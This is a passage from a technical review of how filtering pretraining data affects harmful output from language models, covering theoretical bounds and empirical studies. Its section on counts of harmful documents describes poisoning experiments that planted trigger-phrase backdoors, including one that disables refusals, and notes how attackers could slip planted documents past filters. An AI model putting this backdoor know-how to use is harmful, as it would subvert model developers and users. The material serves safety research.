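| 0.001 | 0.5 | 39% | 40% | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 16% |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.50% | 0.69% | 5.1% |

With a divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the model gives the actual next token about 1% less probability, on a geometric average, than a perfect model would. These divergences add up over a document, and after 500 tokens they total 5 nats, which makes the bound useless.

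The bound is so weak because it has to hold even for a model whose only error is sometimes producing harmful text. Most of a real model's divergence probably comes from misjudging names, numbers and phrasing. An untrained network also starts out producing random tokens, and a clean corpus gives it no threats to copy. The true rate of harmful output is therefore likely to be far below the bound, but ε doesn't show how far.

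As the comparison with fine-tuning showed, pretraining penalises residual harm only lightly. A harmful output rate of 1% adds about 0.01 nats to the loss per document. In a 500-token document, that is 0.00002 nats per token, which random variation between training batches could easily hide.

### Why the test loss does not reveal ε

A developer can measure a model's cross-entropy loss on held-out documents, but that loss is the sum of the divergence ε and the entropy of the cleaned text, which is the loss a perfect model would have. Nobody knows the entropy of web text precisely. A loss of 2 nats per token could consist of 1.99 entropy and 0.01 divergence, or 1.5 entropy and 0.5 divergence.

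Training a better model gives only a lower limit on the first model's divergence, and the bound on harm needs an upper limit. If the second model reaches a loss of 1.95, for example, the first model's divergence must be at least 0.05 nats per token. The developer could estimate the entropy by training a series of larger models and extrapolating their losses, but to establish a divergence of 0.00001 nats per token, the estimate would have to be accurate to five parts in a million.

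Measuring the loss itself that precisely would also be difficult. If the average loss per token varies between documents with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, a standard error of 0.00001 nats requires 900 million held-out documents.

A low training loss does not show that ε is small, because a model can memorise its training documents. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model never makes an error if it only recites random documents from an error-free corpus. Such a model has an infinite ε, since it gives zero probability to any other document. A small ε is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a low harmful output rate. A developer who wants to know the rate would do better to sample the model's output and count the harmful samples.

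### Errors from error-free text

Kalai and colleagues' result about models trained on error-free text, mentioned earlier, works in the other direction by setting a minimum error rate.

Their theorem divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. It then turns the language model into a classifier, which accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Half of the classifier's test examples come from the corpus and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. If the classifier is wrong on a share c of them, then

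model's error rate ≥ 2c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the corpus above it. Sampling from both gives an estimate of δ. The argument at the start about the slope of the loss implies that δ should be small after pretraining.

The proof only requires adding probabilities. Twice the classifier's error, 2c, is the share of the corpus below the threshold plus the share of E above it. Each error above the threshold has a model probability greater than 1/|E|, so the share of E above it is at most the probability that the model produces one of those errors. The share of the corpus below the threshold is within δ of the probability that the model produces a text below it. That probability comes from errors and at most |V| valid texts, and the valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| because each has probability at most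 1/|E|. Therefore, 2c is at most the model's total error rate plus |V|/|E| plus δ.

Birthdays are the paper's main example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates, so the model can only learn a birthday by seeing it. In a second theorem, the error rate is at least the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, minus some corrections. If that share is 20%, the minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion training examples and 7.7% with a million, minus δ in both cases. By the direct bound, a model with a 19% error rate must diverge from its error-free corpus by at least 0.21 nats.

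Kalai and colleagues don't apply their theorem to harmful text. It can be adapted by replacing E with H and V with the set of harmless texts, but the resulting bound is often uninformative. Plausible harmless texts probably far outnumber harmful ones, and since c can hardly exceed one half, the bound drops to about zero once there are as many harmless texts as harmful ones. Insults and threats are also fairly easy to distinguish from ordinary text, which makes c small. The theorem therefore sets no useful minimum for how often a model trained on clean text will produce abuse.

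It has more force if the policy counts dangerous misinformation as harmful. Suppose a user asks for the maximum dose of a rare drug, and 95 of the 100 plausible answers would be dangerous. A model with no information about the drug gives each answer a probability of 1%. That is just below the threshold of 1/95, so the classifier rejects every answer and is wrong half the time. The prompt version of the theorem then gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 5/95, or 94.7%, and the model's actual rate is 95%. A better filter cannot help, because the corpus already contains no wrong doses.

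The model could avoid the error by answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for calibrated models. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database, and otherwise answered "I don't know", would make no errors but would be a poor model of its corpus. Developers can make a model behave more like this system after pretraining, but doing so increases δ.

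### Learning to generate against an opponent

Other theoretical work studies what a learner can guarantee when an opponent chooses the order of the training text. Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced the basic game in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024). In this game, a language is any infinite set of strings, and the players know a collection of candidate languages. The opponent secretly picks one as the target and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually revealing all of them. After each string, the learner outputs a new one that should belong to the target, but gets no feedback on whether it does. The learner wins if it makes only finitely many mistakes.

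The learner can always win if the collection is countable, meaning that its candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner looks for candidates that fit everything revealed so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits. It then generates from the latest of these. Once the target meets both conditions, every later candidate that meets them lies inside the target, so the learner's strings are correct. The learner may never identify the target, and Mark Gold proved in 1967 that for some collections no learner can.

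Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result applies directly to a perfectly filtered corpus, although their game does not include filtering. Each candidate is a possible language with a possible harmful set removed. If there are countably many languages and harmful sets, there are countably many candidates. If each candidate also contains infinitely many harmless strings, a learner that sees only harmless strings will eventually stop producing harmful ones.

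*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies what happens without such a filter. The opponent picks a target language and a harmful language, which may overlap, and reveals labeled strings from both. A string in both languages can appear as an ordinary member of the target long before the opponent labels it harmful. The learner must eventually output only unseen strings that are in the target and not harmful. If only finitely many such strings exist, it must eventually output a special symbol for "nothing safe to say".

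No learner can win this game for every pair of collections. For example, suppose the target is all whole numbers, and the harmful language is either all of them or the even numbers plus every odd number up to some limit. The opponent labels numbers as though there were a limit and waits for the learner to output a number instead of the special symbol. The learner must eventually output one, because infinitely many odd numbers above any limit are safe. The opponent then raises the limit past that number and waits again. If this continues forever, every number is harmful, and the learner has output harmful numbers infinitely often.

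Anastasopoulos and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a safe generator would let a learner work out which candidates contain which others and so identify the target, which would contradict Gold's result. Their proof assumes that, by some finite time, the revealed strings will have eliminated every wrong candidate that the learner ranks ahead of the target. That assumption can fail when there are infinitely many candidates, but the example with whole numbers shows that the conclusion is correct.

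Extra information can make the problem solvable. Gold showed that a learner can identify the target if it eventually sees every string with a label for whether it belongs. Labelled harmful strings provide only part of this information, because strings outside both languages never appear. Anastasopoulos and colleagues prove that, even with these labels, identifying the exact safe set is still impossible in general. Perfect filtering before training also helps, by ensuring that the learner never sees a string that later turns out to be harmful.

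#### Missed strings and total mistakes

Real filters miss some harmful text, which corresponds to a game in which the opponent inserts stray strings from outside the target. In *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, Li and Zhang (2026) review and extend the results on this version. The learner can still win for every countable collection if the number of strays is finite. But Li and Zhang construct an uncountable collection for which a single stray prevents any learner from guaranteeing that it will stop making mistakes by a deadline independent of the order of the strings, a guarantee that is possible without strays.

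Mehrotra and colleagues showed that when strays never stop appearing, a learner can win for every countable collection only if the share of strays tends to zero as the game goes on. A filter with constant recall leaves a constant share, such as 0.053%, however large the corpus becomes. The general guarantee for a perfectly filtered corpus then no longer holds, though a learner may still win for particular collections.

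A learner can also make any finite number of mistakes and still win in the limit. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) therefore counts the mistakes, and gives an algorithm that makes at most log₂ N of them, rounded down, for a finite collection of N languages. A learner with a million candidate languages would make at most 19.

The algorithm starts by giving each of the N candidate languages a weight of 1. At each step it outputs the unseen string whose languages have the greatest total weight. When the opponent reveals the next string, the algorithm sets the weight of every language that lacks it to zero, and doubles the weight of every language that contains it but not the algorithm's own output. The total weight never rises, because the algorithm chose the string with the most weight, so the languages it doubles weigh no more than those it eliminates.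 Each mistake doubles the weight of the target language, which cannot exceed the initial total of N, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes.

For an infinite numbered collection, a version of the algorithm makes at most about 3 log₂ i + 0.7 mistakes when the target is language number i, or about 60 for the millionth language. But keeping the total low can delay the last mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues construct a collection in which any learner that makes its last mistake within the best known time bounds must make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to i.

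If the target is the set of harmless strings, these theorems limit the total number of harmful outputs, so their rate falls towards zero over a long game. But a real language model has an enormous number of candidates. If they include everything that a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters could represent, log₂ N is 112 billion. The learner in the game also sees a new correct string after every output, whereas a base model's training ends before people use it.

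### What the average over prompts allows

Generalisation bounds address the finite corpus more directly, by comparing a model's performance on its training data with its performance on new data from the same source. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) prove one for language models. They use a PAC-Bayes theorem, which treats the model as random, with one probability distribution over possible models before training and another after it. The penalty for a finite sample depends on how far apart these two distributions are.

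Their measure of error is the total variation distance between the model's responses to a prompt and the responses in the world that produced the corpus. If the corpus contains n independently drawn prompts, then with probability at least 1 − δ

average distance on new prompts ≤ average distance on training prompts + √((D + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

where D is the KL divergence between the two distributions over models, and δ is now the chance that the bound fails. Su and colleagues estimate that D grows in proportion to the number of parameters and that n is much larger, which makes the last term less than 1. That is a low standard for bounding rare harm. If D is a billion nats and n is 100 billion, the last term is about 7%. To reduce it to 0.1%, the corpus would need 500 trillion prompts.

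Su and colleagues use the theorem to argue that a well-trained model will reproduce the harm in its corpus. They call a concept harmful if at least a fraction 1 − η of real-world responses to it are harmful. If η is 10% and the model's responses to a prompt containing such a concept are within a distance of 20% of the real-world distribution, at least 70% of the model's responses must be harmful.

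The paper stops at that conclusion, but the inequality also limits how often a model trained on a cleaned corpus responds harmfully. If the corpus gives harmful responses to a prompt 0.1% of the time and the model's distance from the corpus is at most 2%, the model's harmful rate is at most 2.1%. Both uses of the inequality require the developer to know that distance on the training prompts. Su and colleagues expect it to be small because pretraining lowers the cross-entropy loss, but putting a number on it again requires the unknown entropy of the text.

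If prompts about harmful subjects make up a share α of all prompts, the average distance on them could be as much as 1/α times the overall average, because all the model's errors might fall on those prompts. With α = 1%, an overall average of 0.1% allows 10% on harmful subjects. Filtering loosens this limit because it removes most documents on those subjects, which lowers α. If α falls to 0.053%, an overall average of 0.01% allows 19%.

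### An imitator that asks for help

A model could avoid this problem by detecting when its training data leaves the answer open. The cautious imitator described earlier does this by giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the humans assigns to it. Whatever probability remains is the probability that it asks for help. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove guarantees for this kind of imitator. Their imitator starts with a countable set of models of a human demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts.

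At every step, the imitator uses only the models whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models at least as likely (α is a setting here, unrelated to the share of prompts above). If one of these models assigns an abusive reply a 2% chance and another assigns it zero, the imitator will not write that reply on its own.

If the true model of the demonstrator is among the models the imitator treats as plausible, the imitator is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Querying the demonstrator for help can still raise the action's overall probability, to at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of a query. These factors multiply over many steps, so the imitator must not query too often. The researchers prove that the expected sum of θ cubed over all time is finite, which forces queries to become rarer.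 They also prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always stays in the plausible set, where w is the true model's prior weight.

Together, these results imply that an event that is very unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator, but the guarantee is weak. For a run of 1,000 steps with two possible actions, w = 1% and α = 0.01%, the formula gives a limit below 1 only for events with a probability of less than about e^(−17,000,000) under the demonstrator, which in practice means things the demonstrator would never do.

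The imitator did far better than this in a toy simulation, where it recommended restaurants to three fussy clients who would leave the travel agency if its recommendations stopped matching their tastes. With about half a million candidate models, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, or in about 4% of the cases where a client needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

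Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the set may not contain the true model and that they have no general advice on choosing α. A base language model also has no one to query while it generates text. It could stop instead, but its developer would need several models whose disagreements reliably showed where the corpus lacked information, and similar networks trained on the same cleaned corpus might well make the same mistake.

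### Counts instead of shares

The bounds on output so far all depend on the share of harmful documents, but a small share of a large corpus is still many documents. With a billion documents, the running example has 10 million harmful ones, and a filter with 95% recall misses 500,000 of them. Whether a model learns a particular behaviour from the missed documents may depend more on how many of them teach it than on how much harmless text surrounds them.

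Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by planting documents in the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that would make models produce gibberish after the trigger but behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the largest of these trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter.

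The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They considered an increase of 50 enough to show a successful attack, and by the end of training with 250 or 500 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 in all of the models. The 250 documents contained 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

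Further experiments on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, used a trigger that switched the output from English to German. The researchers resumed training from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The model needed more of them when many were packed into the same batch, perhaps because it learns from repeated updates and each batch gives only one. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had introduced it.

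The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Adding more clean examples made little difference to the attack, and the model still refused when the trigger was absent.

These results are consistent with the direct bound. The trigger almost never appears in ordinary text, so a model can produce gibberish after it every time while its unprompted rate of gibberish stays close to 0.00016%. In the corpus, gibberish follows the trigger 100% of the time, and a model that fits the corpus well should copy that proportion too. Clean documents do little to weaken this association because none of them contains the trigger.

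The harmful documents that a filter misses by accident are usually more varied than planted ones, which all pair the same unusual phrase with the same response. The accidental misses include insults, threats, instructions and other material, and many of their openings also occur in harmless documents. If an opening leads to an insult in 250 documents and to something harmless in 250,000, a well-fitted model will produce the insult about 0.1% of the time. More harmless text with that opening would lower the rate further. For this sort of harm, the share of harmful documents matters much more than their absolute count.

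But some accidental misses could resemble planted ones. A forum with its own coded vocabulary might supply thousands of documents that a classifier fails to recognise, and its code words would then work much like a trigger. Many copies of a single recipe under the same distinctive title could have the same effect. Souly and colleagues tested neither case, and 250 documents is not a general threshold, since a recipe may be harder to learn than a switch to gibberish or German. Still, a low residual rate is little reassurance if the misses are concentrated on one subject.

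Lowering the residual rate enough to rule out such clusters would be very difficult. The filter would need a recall of 99.999% to leave at most 100 of the 10 million harmful documents. To confirm this, people would have to read about 30 million randomly sampled documents and find nothing harmful.

An attacker makes the problem even harder. If a filter caught 95% of planted documents, the attacker could plant 5,000 to have 250 survive. Usually the attacker would not need to plant so many, because they can write documents that contain nothing harmful for a classifier to detect. The planted documents in the main experiment contained only ordinary text, a trigger phrase and random tokens.

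## How far harmful output has fallen in trained models

Nobody can measure the divergence between a model and its corpus precisely enough to bound rare harm, so developers have to sample from the model and count the harmful texts. Several research groups have done this for base models trained on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus, and filtering lowered harmful output each time. In the most detailed comparison, however, the researchers had to remove 78% of the documents to cut the rate of harmful output without a prompt to about a quarter of its original value.

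### Sampling and scoring

To estimate an unprompted rate, a developer samples texts from the model without a prompt, has a judge label each one, and divides the number of harmful texts by the total. The judge can be a person, a classifier or another language model. A prompted rate also requires a set of prompts. For a fixed number of samples, using a new prompt for each one gives the most precise estimate of the average rate over a population of prompts. Taking many samples from each prompt shows how much the rate varies between prompts.

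The rate of harmful output also depends on how the developer samples tokens. A temperature below 1 raises the probability of the most likely tokens, which usually makes rare continuations rarer. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled responses to one prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 and four at 1.0.

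Many studies report the measure from Gehman and colleagues described earlier, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic (scores above 0.5), or expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. If each continuation is independently toxic with probability h, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is 1 − (1 − h)^25. Halving h from 0.2% to 0.1% lowers this chance from 4.9% to 2.5%, but halving h from 10% to 5% lowers it only from 93% to 72%. The chance of at least one toxic continuation therefore understates improvements on prompts that often lead to toxic text.

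Expected maximum toxicity can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose that every text from model A scores 0.4, while model B's texts score 0.9 in 1% of cases and 0.1 otherwise. Model B has the lower expected maximum, 0.28 compared with 0.4, even though 1% of its texts count as toxic and none of model A's do. A developer who wants to bound the rate of harmful output should report the share of samples that are harmful.

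Measuring a low rate of harmful output takes many samples. Under the exact binomial bound used earlier to audit documents, a developer needs about 3,000 samples, none of them harmful, to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Estimating a rate of 0.053% with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 190,000 samples, of which about 100 would be harmful. Generating that many short texts takes little compute, but people can't read them all, so most studies rely on a classifier to label them.

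### Outputs too rare for plain sampling

A small sample of responses can miss much of a model's harmful output and hide differences between models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five safety-trained chat models on 313 harmful requests. When they always chose the most likely token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

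These figures depend heavily on the judge, which was a fine-tuned language model. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. They add a vector to the model's internal activations to push it towards harmful answers. They then sample from this unsafe version and weight each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response with probability 0.0001 and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the response appears about 100 times, and each appearance counts as 0.0005. The total is about 0.05, and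 dividing it by 500 gives about 0.0001, the probability under the original model.

Real models have many harmful responses with very different weights, so the method reduces the number of samples needed by less than in this example. Angell and colleagues matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method is correct on average if the unsafe version can produce everything that the original can. If the unsafe version almost never produces some kind of harm that the original does produce, the estimate will usually be too low. To reduce this problem, the researchers mix the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version's, or switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

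An unfiltered base model could serve as the unsafe version of a filtered one, since it already produces harmful text more often. This would probably work best on short texts, because small differences between the two models' token probabilities multiply as a text gets longer.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They therefore used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample, to predict harm on new requests from the ones they had tested. They report that the predictions were accurate for both average and worst-case harm. The method assumes that future requests resemble the tested ones, but an attacker's requests may not.

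Importance sampling gives estimates, whereas Nazeri and colleagues compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful response to a single prompt. They treat all possible responses as paths through a tree whose branches are tokens. The probability of a response is the product of the model's token probabilities along its path. A program searches part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. This total is a lower bound because any harmful responses the search missed would only add to it.

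To find harmful branches of the search quickly, Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal activations over 64 harmful responses and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference between the two averages as a direction. The program then extends partial responses that are both likely and close to that direction. A bad direction makes the search less efficient, but the lower bound remains valid. Once a partial response is harmful, the program counts every continuation of it as harmful too.

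In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 tokens and a temperature of 1. Plain sampling produced no harmful responses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to 5.2% for the rate of harmful responses. Tree search raised the lower limit to about 4 in 10 million, which proves that the model can give a harmful answer, but the two limits are still very far apart.

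A developer who has filtered a corpus mainly needs the upper limit, which the tree search does not improve. In principle, a search could lower that limit by adding up the probabilities of complete harmless responses and subtracting the total from 1. But harmless text is so varied that any feasible search would cover only a tiny part of it, except perhaps when the model nearly always gives the same short refusal.

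The guarantee also depends on the definition of harm. In three of their four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. This definition meets their method's requirement that a harmful response stay harmful however it continues. A judge that considers context might violate that requirement by clearing a text that quotes a threat and then condemns it.

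### Removing toxic pages from C4

The most detailed measurements of filtering come from DeepMind's *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). Welbl, Glaese and colleagues trained base models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing documents whose Perspective API toxicity score exceeded a threshold, then measured toxicity in continuations of up to 20 tokens. The last three columns of the table give the chance of at least one toxic text in 25, and the per-sample rate assumes independent samples.

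| Documents removed | Share kept | Unprompted rate per sample | Unprompted, in 25 | Non-toxic prompts, in 25 | Toxic prompts, in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.70% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 0.38% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 0.47% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 0.16% | 4% | 17% | 41% |

The strictest filter lowered the unprompted rate of toxic output by a factor of 4.3, but toxic prompts still raised the rate considerably. On these prompts, the filtered model had a 41% chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 samples. That implies an average rate of at least 2.1% per sample, about 13 times the unprompted rate.

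Reducing toxicity this way discarded a lot of data and made the model worse at predicting text. Only 0.6% of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, meaning the classifier rated them more likely toxic than not, and the strictest filter removed about 130 documents for each of these. The resulting model predicted C4 about as well as a model less than a third of its size, with 417 million parameters, trained on unfiltered data. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones. Human raters nevertheless found little difference in how grammatical and comprehensible the models' texts were.

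Filtering increased the loss more on Wikipedia sentences about female actors than on those about male actors, although the unfiltered model predicted both almost equally well. It also increased the loss more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, which the unfiltered model already predicted better.

A model's loss can change only slightly even when what it writes changes a lot, and the same is true of KL divergence per token. If a filter on a model's output passes texts about some group only 1% of the time, the loss on each of these texts rises by at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is a tiny increase per token in a text of hundreds of tokens. Welbl and colleagues prove this limit for filters at generation time and warn that filtering the training data can cause similar problems.

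They also tested such an output filter. It drew up to four texts from the unfiltered model and returned the first that a separate classifier rated safe, or the safest of the four if none passed. The chance of at least one toxic text among 25 fell to 1% without a prompt, 5% on non-toxic prompts and 31% on toxic ones, all lower than with the strictest corpus filter. But as with rejection sampling, anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter.

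### When the filter is also the judge

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective API both to filter the corpus and to score the output, which can make a filter look better than it is. For example, if a classifier detects ordinary insults but misses coded ones, and each kind makes up half of the harmful documents, filtering removes only the ordinary insults and the trained model still produces the coded ones. If 1% of the original corpus was harmful, the true rate of harmful output falls only from 1% to about 0.5%, but the same classifier measures a fall from 0.5% to zero.

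Welbl and colleagues checked the classifier's scores against human judgment. For each method, they had at least three people rate each of 300 samples. They deliberately included extra samples with high classifier scores, then adjusted the averages to compensate. Average human ratings of toxicity broadly agreed with the classifier's scores, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the classifier.

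The check also revealed the opposite error from the one in the example. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people judged far fewer to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger methods. After the strongest measures, most high-scoring texts were false positives. For the model with the strictest corpus filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". The classifier therefore probably overstated the remaining toxicity among the texts it flagged. The study provides less evidence about harmful texts with low scores, because the raters saw relatively few of them.

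In a smaller test, the researchers prompted the models with tweets and had people rate 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. With filtering, the average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned English. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.04, so neither fall is conclusive by itself. The classifier scored continuations of the African-American English prompts as more toxic, with and without filtering, whereas people gave similar ratings for the two dialects.

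Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used different tools for filtering and judging. They wrote sentences typical of the views they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American," and used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to compute how likely each sentence was to follow each document. They first filtered the corpus with a list of banned words, then removed documents that made any of the sentences too likely. The resulting corpus was 3.7% smaller than the original. Perspective API, which they used for judging, did not flag most of the documents that the likelihood filter had removed.

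In one study, researchers trained base models with 355 million parameters and measured the maximum toxicity of their output on a set of prompts. Maximum toxicity was 0.93 without filtering, 0.88 with only the word-list filter and 0.78 with both filters. Fine-tuning the word-list model on the more heavily filtered data lowered its toxicity to 0.80, nearly as low as training from scratch on that data. Accuracy on LAMBADA was 68.0% for the unfiltered model and 67.5% with both filters.

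Some of these differences may be noise. With the word list alone, accuracy on LAMBADA was only 62.2%, and it is hard to see why removing still more text would restore five points. Using one of the sentences alone also gave a lower maximum toxicity, 0.75, than using all of them. The fall from 0.93 to 0.78 is larger than that difference, and every model trained on the likelihood-filtered data scored below the word-list model.

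Human labels suggest that the filter missed most of the harmful documents. Ngo and colleagues had eleven people from their own company label samples, and 9.43% of the documents proposed for removal and 0.66% of those proposed for keeping were harmful. If these shares hold for the whole corpus, of which the researchers removed 3.7%, then about 1% of documents were harmful, as in the running example, and the filter caught only about 35% of them. Filtering would then have reduced the harmful share of the corpus by only a third.

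### The price of milder filters

A developer would rarely accept losing 78% of a corpus. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested milder thresholds on base models with 1.5 billion parameters, also using C4 and Perspective API. They fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared its results with those of a model trained on the full corpus.

| Toxicity threshold | Training data kept | Average change in question answering |
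|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Stricter filters produced base models that generated less toxic text but were worse at identifying it after fine-tuning. Longpre and colleagues note that the filtered corpora were smaller, which may account for some of the loss in question answering. Even so, removing the least toxic 8% of the data improved the question-answering average by 1.7%.

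Removing documents that a classifier rated as low quality, by contrast, made the models answer questions better but generate more toxic text. This fits the earlier finding that quality filters can raise the share of flagged text in the corpus.

Longpre and colleagues also removed whole sources from the Pile. Removing books, which made up 7% of the data, reduced toxic generation by about 6% and the ability to identify toxic text by about 1%, relative to the model trained on everything. Books scored high on quality but also on toxicity, probably because fiction contains strong language and sexual scenes. Removing Wikipedia increased toxic generation by about 4%, since the rest of the corpus then made up a larger share of the training data.

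Longpre and colleagues found that 24% of their C4 data scored above 0.5 for toxicity, whereas Welbl and colleagues found that 0.6% of C4 documents did. The developers of C4 had originally removed every page containing a banned word, but Longpre's version kept those pages. Documents with high toxicity scores were also 2.5 times as long as average, so they make up a larger share of the text than of the documents. Even after adjusting for length, about a tenth of the documents in Longpre's version would score above 0.5. A threshold from one study is therefore a poor guide to how much text it would remove from another version of the same corpus.

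### Comparing the falls with the formulas

In the idealised model, the unprompted harmful output rate equals the harmful share of the corpus. Welbl and colleagues' figures before filtering fit this well: 0.6% of C4's documents and 0.70% of the language model's samples were toxic. The close match is partly luck, because the documents were much longer than the samples. For GPT-2, the corresponding figures were 4.3% of documents and about 1.6% of samples.

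After filtering, the real model no longer matches an ideal one. Removing every document that scores above 0.2 also removes every document that scores above 0.5, the threshold for toxic text, so an ideal model would produce no toxic text. The real model still produced it 0.38% of the time, and the model trained with the strictest filter did so 0.16% of the time. Perfect reweighting would achieve the same reduction as the strictest filter at a strength of only λ ≈ 1.5.

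These results are consistent with the direct bound, which allows a rate of 0.16% if the model's distribution is just 0.0016 nats from a clean one. But they show that the harmful share of a corpus can be a poor predictor of the harmful share of the output. One likely reason is that a long document can have a low score and still contain a toxic sentence, which the model can reproduce as a short sample. False positives probably also contribute to the mismatch. The researchers noticed that cutting off every sample at 20 tokens could leave a fragment of a harmless word that looked like an obscenity.

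The threshold of 0.5 may also miss most of the toxic documents in the corpus. The shares that each filter removed imply that the average score in C4 was at least 7.6%. If the scores were calibrated on web pages, at least 7.6% of the documents were toxic, not 0.6%, and most of them scored below 0.5. Filtering at 0.2 would then have left at least 5% of the corpus toxic. If the scores were not calibrated, the developer can't use them to predict the residual rate.

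For the running example, the formulas predict that filtering will lower harmful output by a factor of 19, from 1% to 0.053%. The conditional training of Korbak and colleagues came closest, lowering the average toxicity score by a factor of 13, but it kept the toxic text in the corpus. A developer should treat the factor of 19 as a best case and sample from the trained model to measure the actual reduction.

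### Harm after safety training or steering

Most people use chat models rather than base models, and further training can reverse the ranking of two base models. The comparison by Maini and colleagues described earlier used models with 1.7 billion parameters. Pretraining only on the safest documents made the model comply with more harmful requests after safety training and fine-tuning on mathematics. The researchers then added other kinds of data one at a time.

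| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after both stages |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only documents graded 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten harmful documents added | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With harmfulness tags added | about 8% |

All of the improvement over raw data came from text that the researchers had added or marked. They also tested base models directly by rewriting harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the models to complete. The standard model completed 44% of these harmfully, and the model with the full set of additions completed 11% harmfully. The researchers did not report this test for a model with filtering alone, so it is unclear how much filtering contributed to the drop. Right after safety training, before the mathematics training, all the models had harmful response rates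 near zero, so an evaluation at that stage would have missed the differences between them.

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues against filtering. The team trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from the forum 4chan, which made up between zero and 25% of the training data. As the share of 4chan text rose, the base models produced more toxic text, as expected from the cross-entropy argument, but also became better at detecting toxicity.

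The researchers then steered the models by shifting the activations of 30 attention heads away from a direction associated with toxicity. With this steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained on C4 alone. Past a certain amount, more 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again. Models trained on toxic data also had a better tradeoff between low toxicity and general ability than several alternatives, including ordinary fine-tuning.

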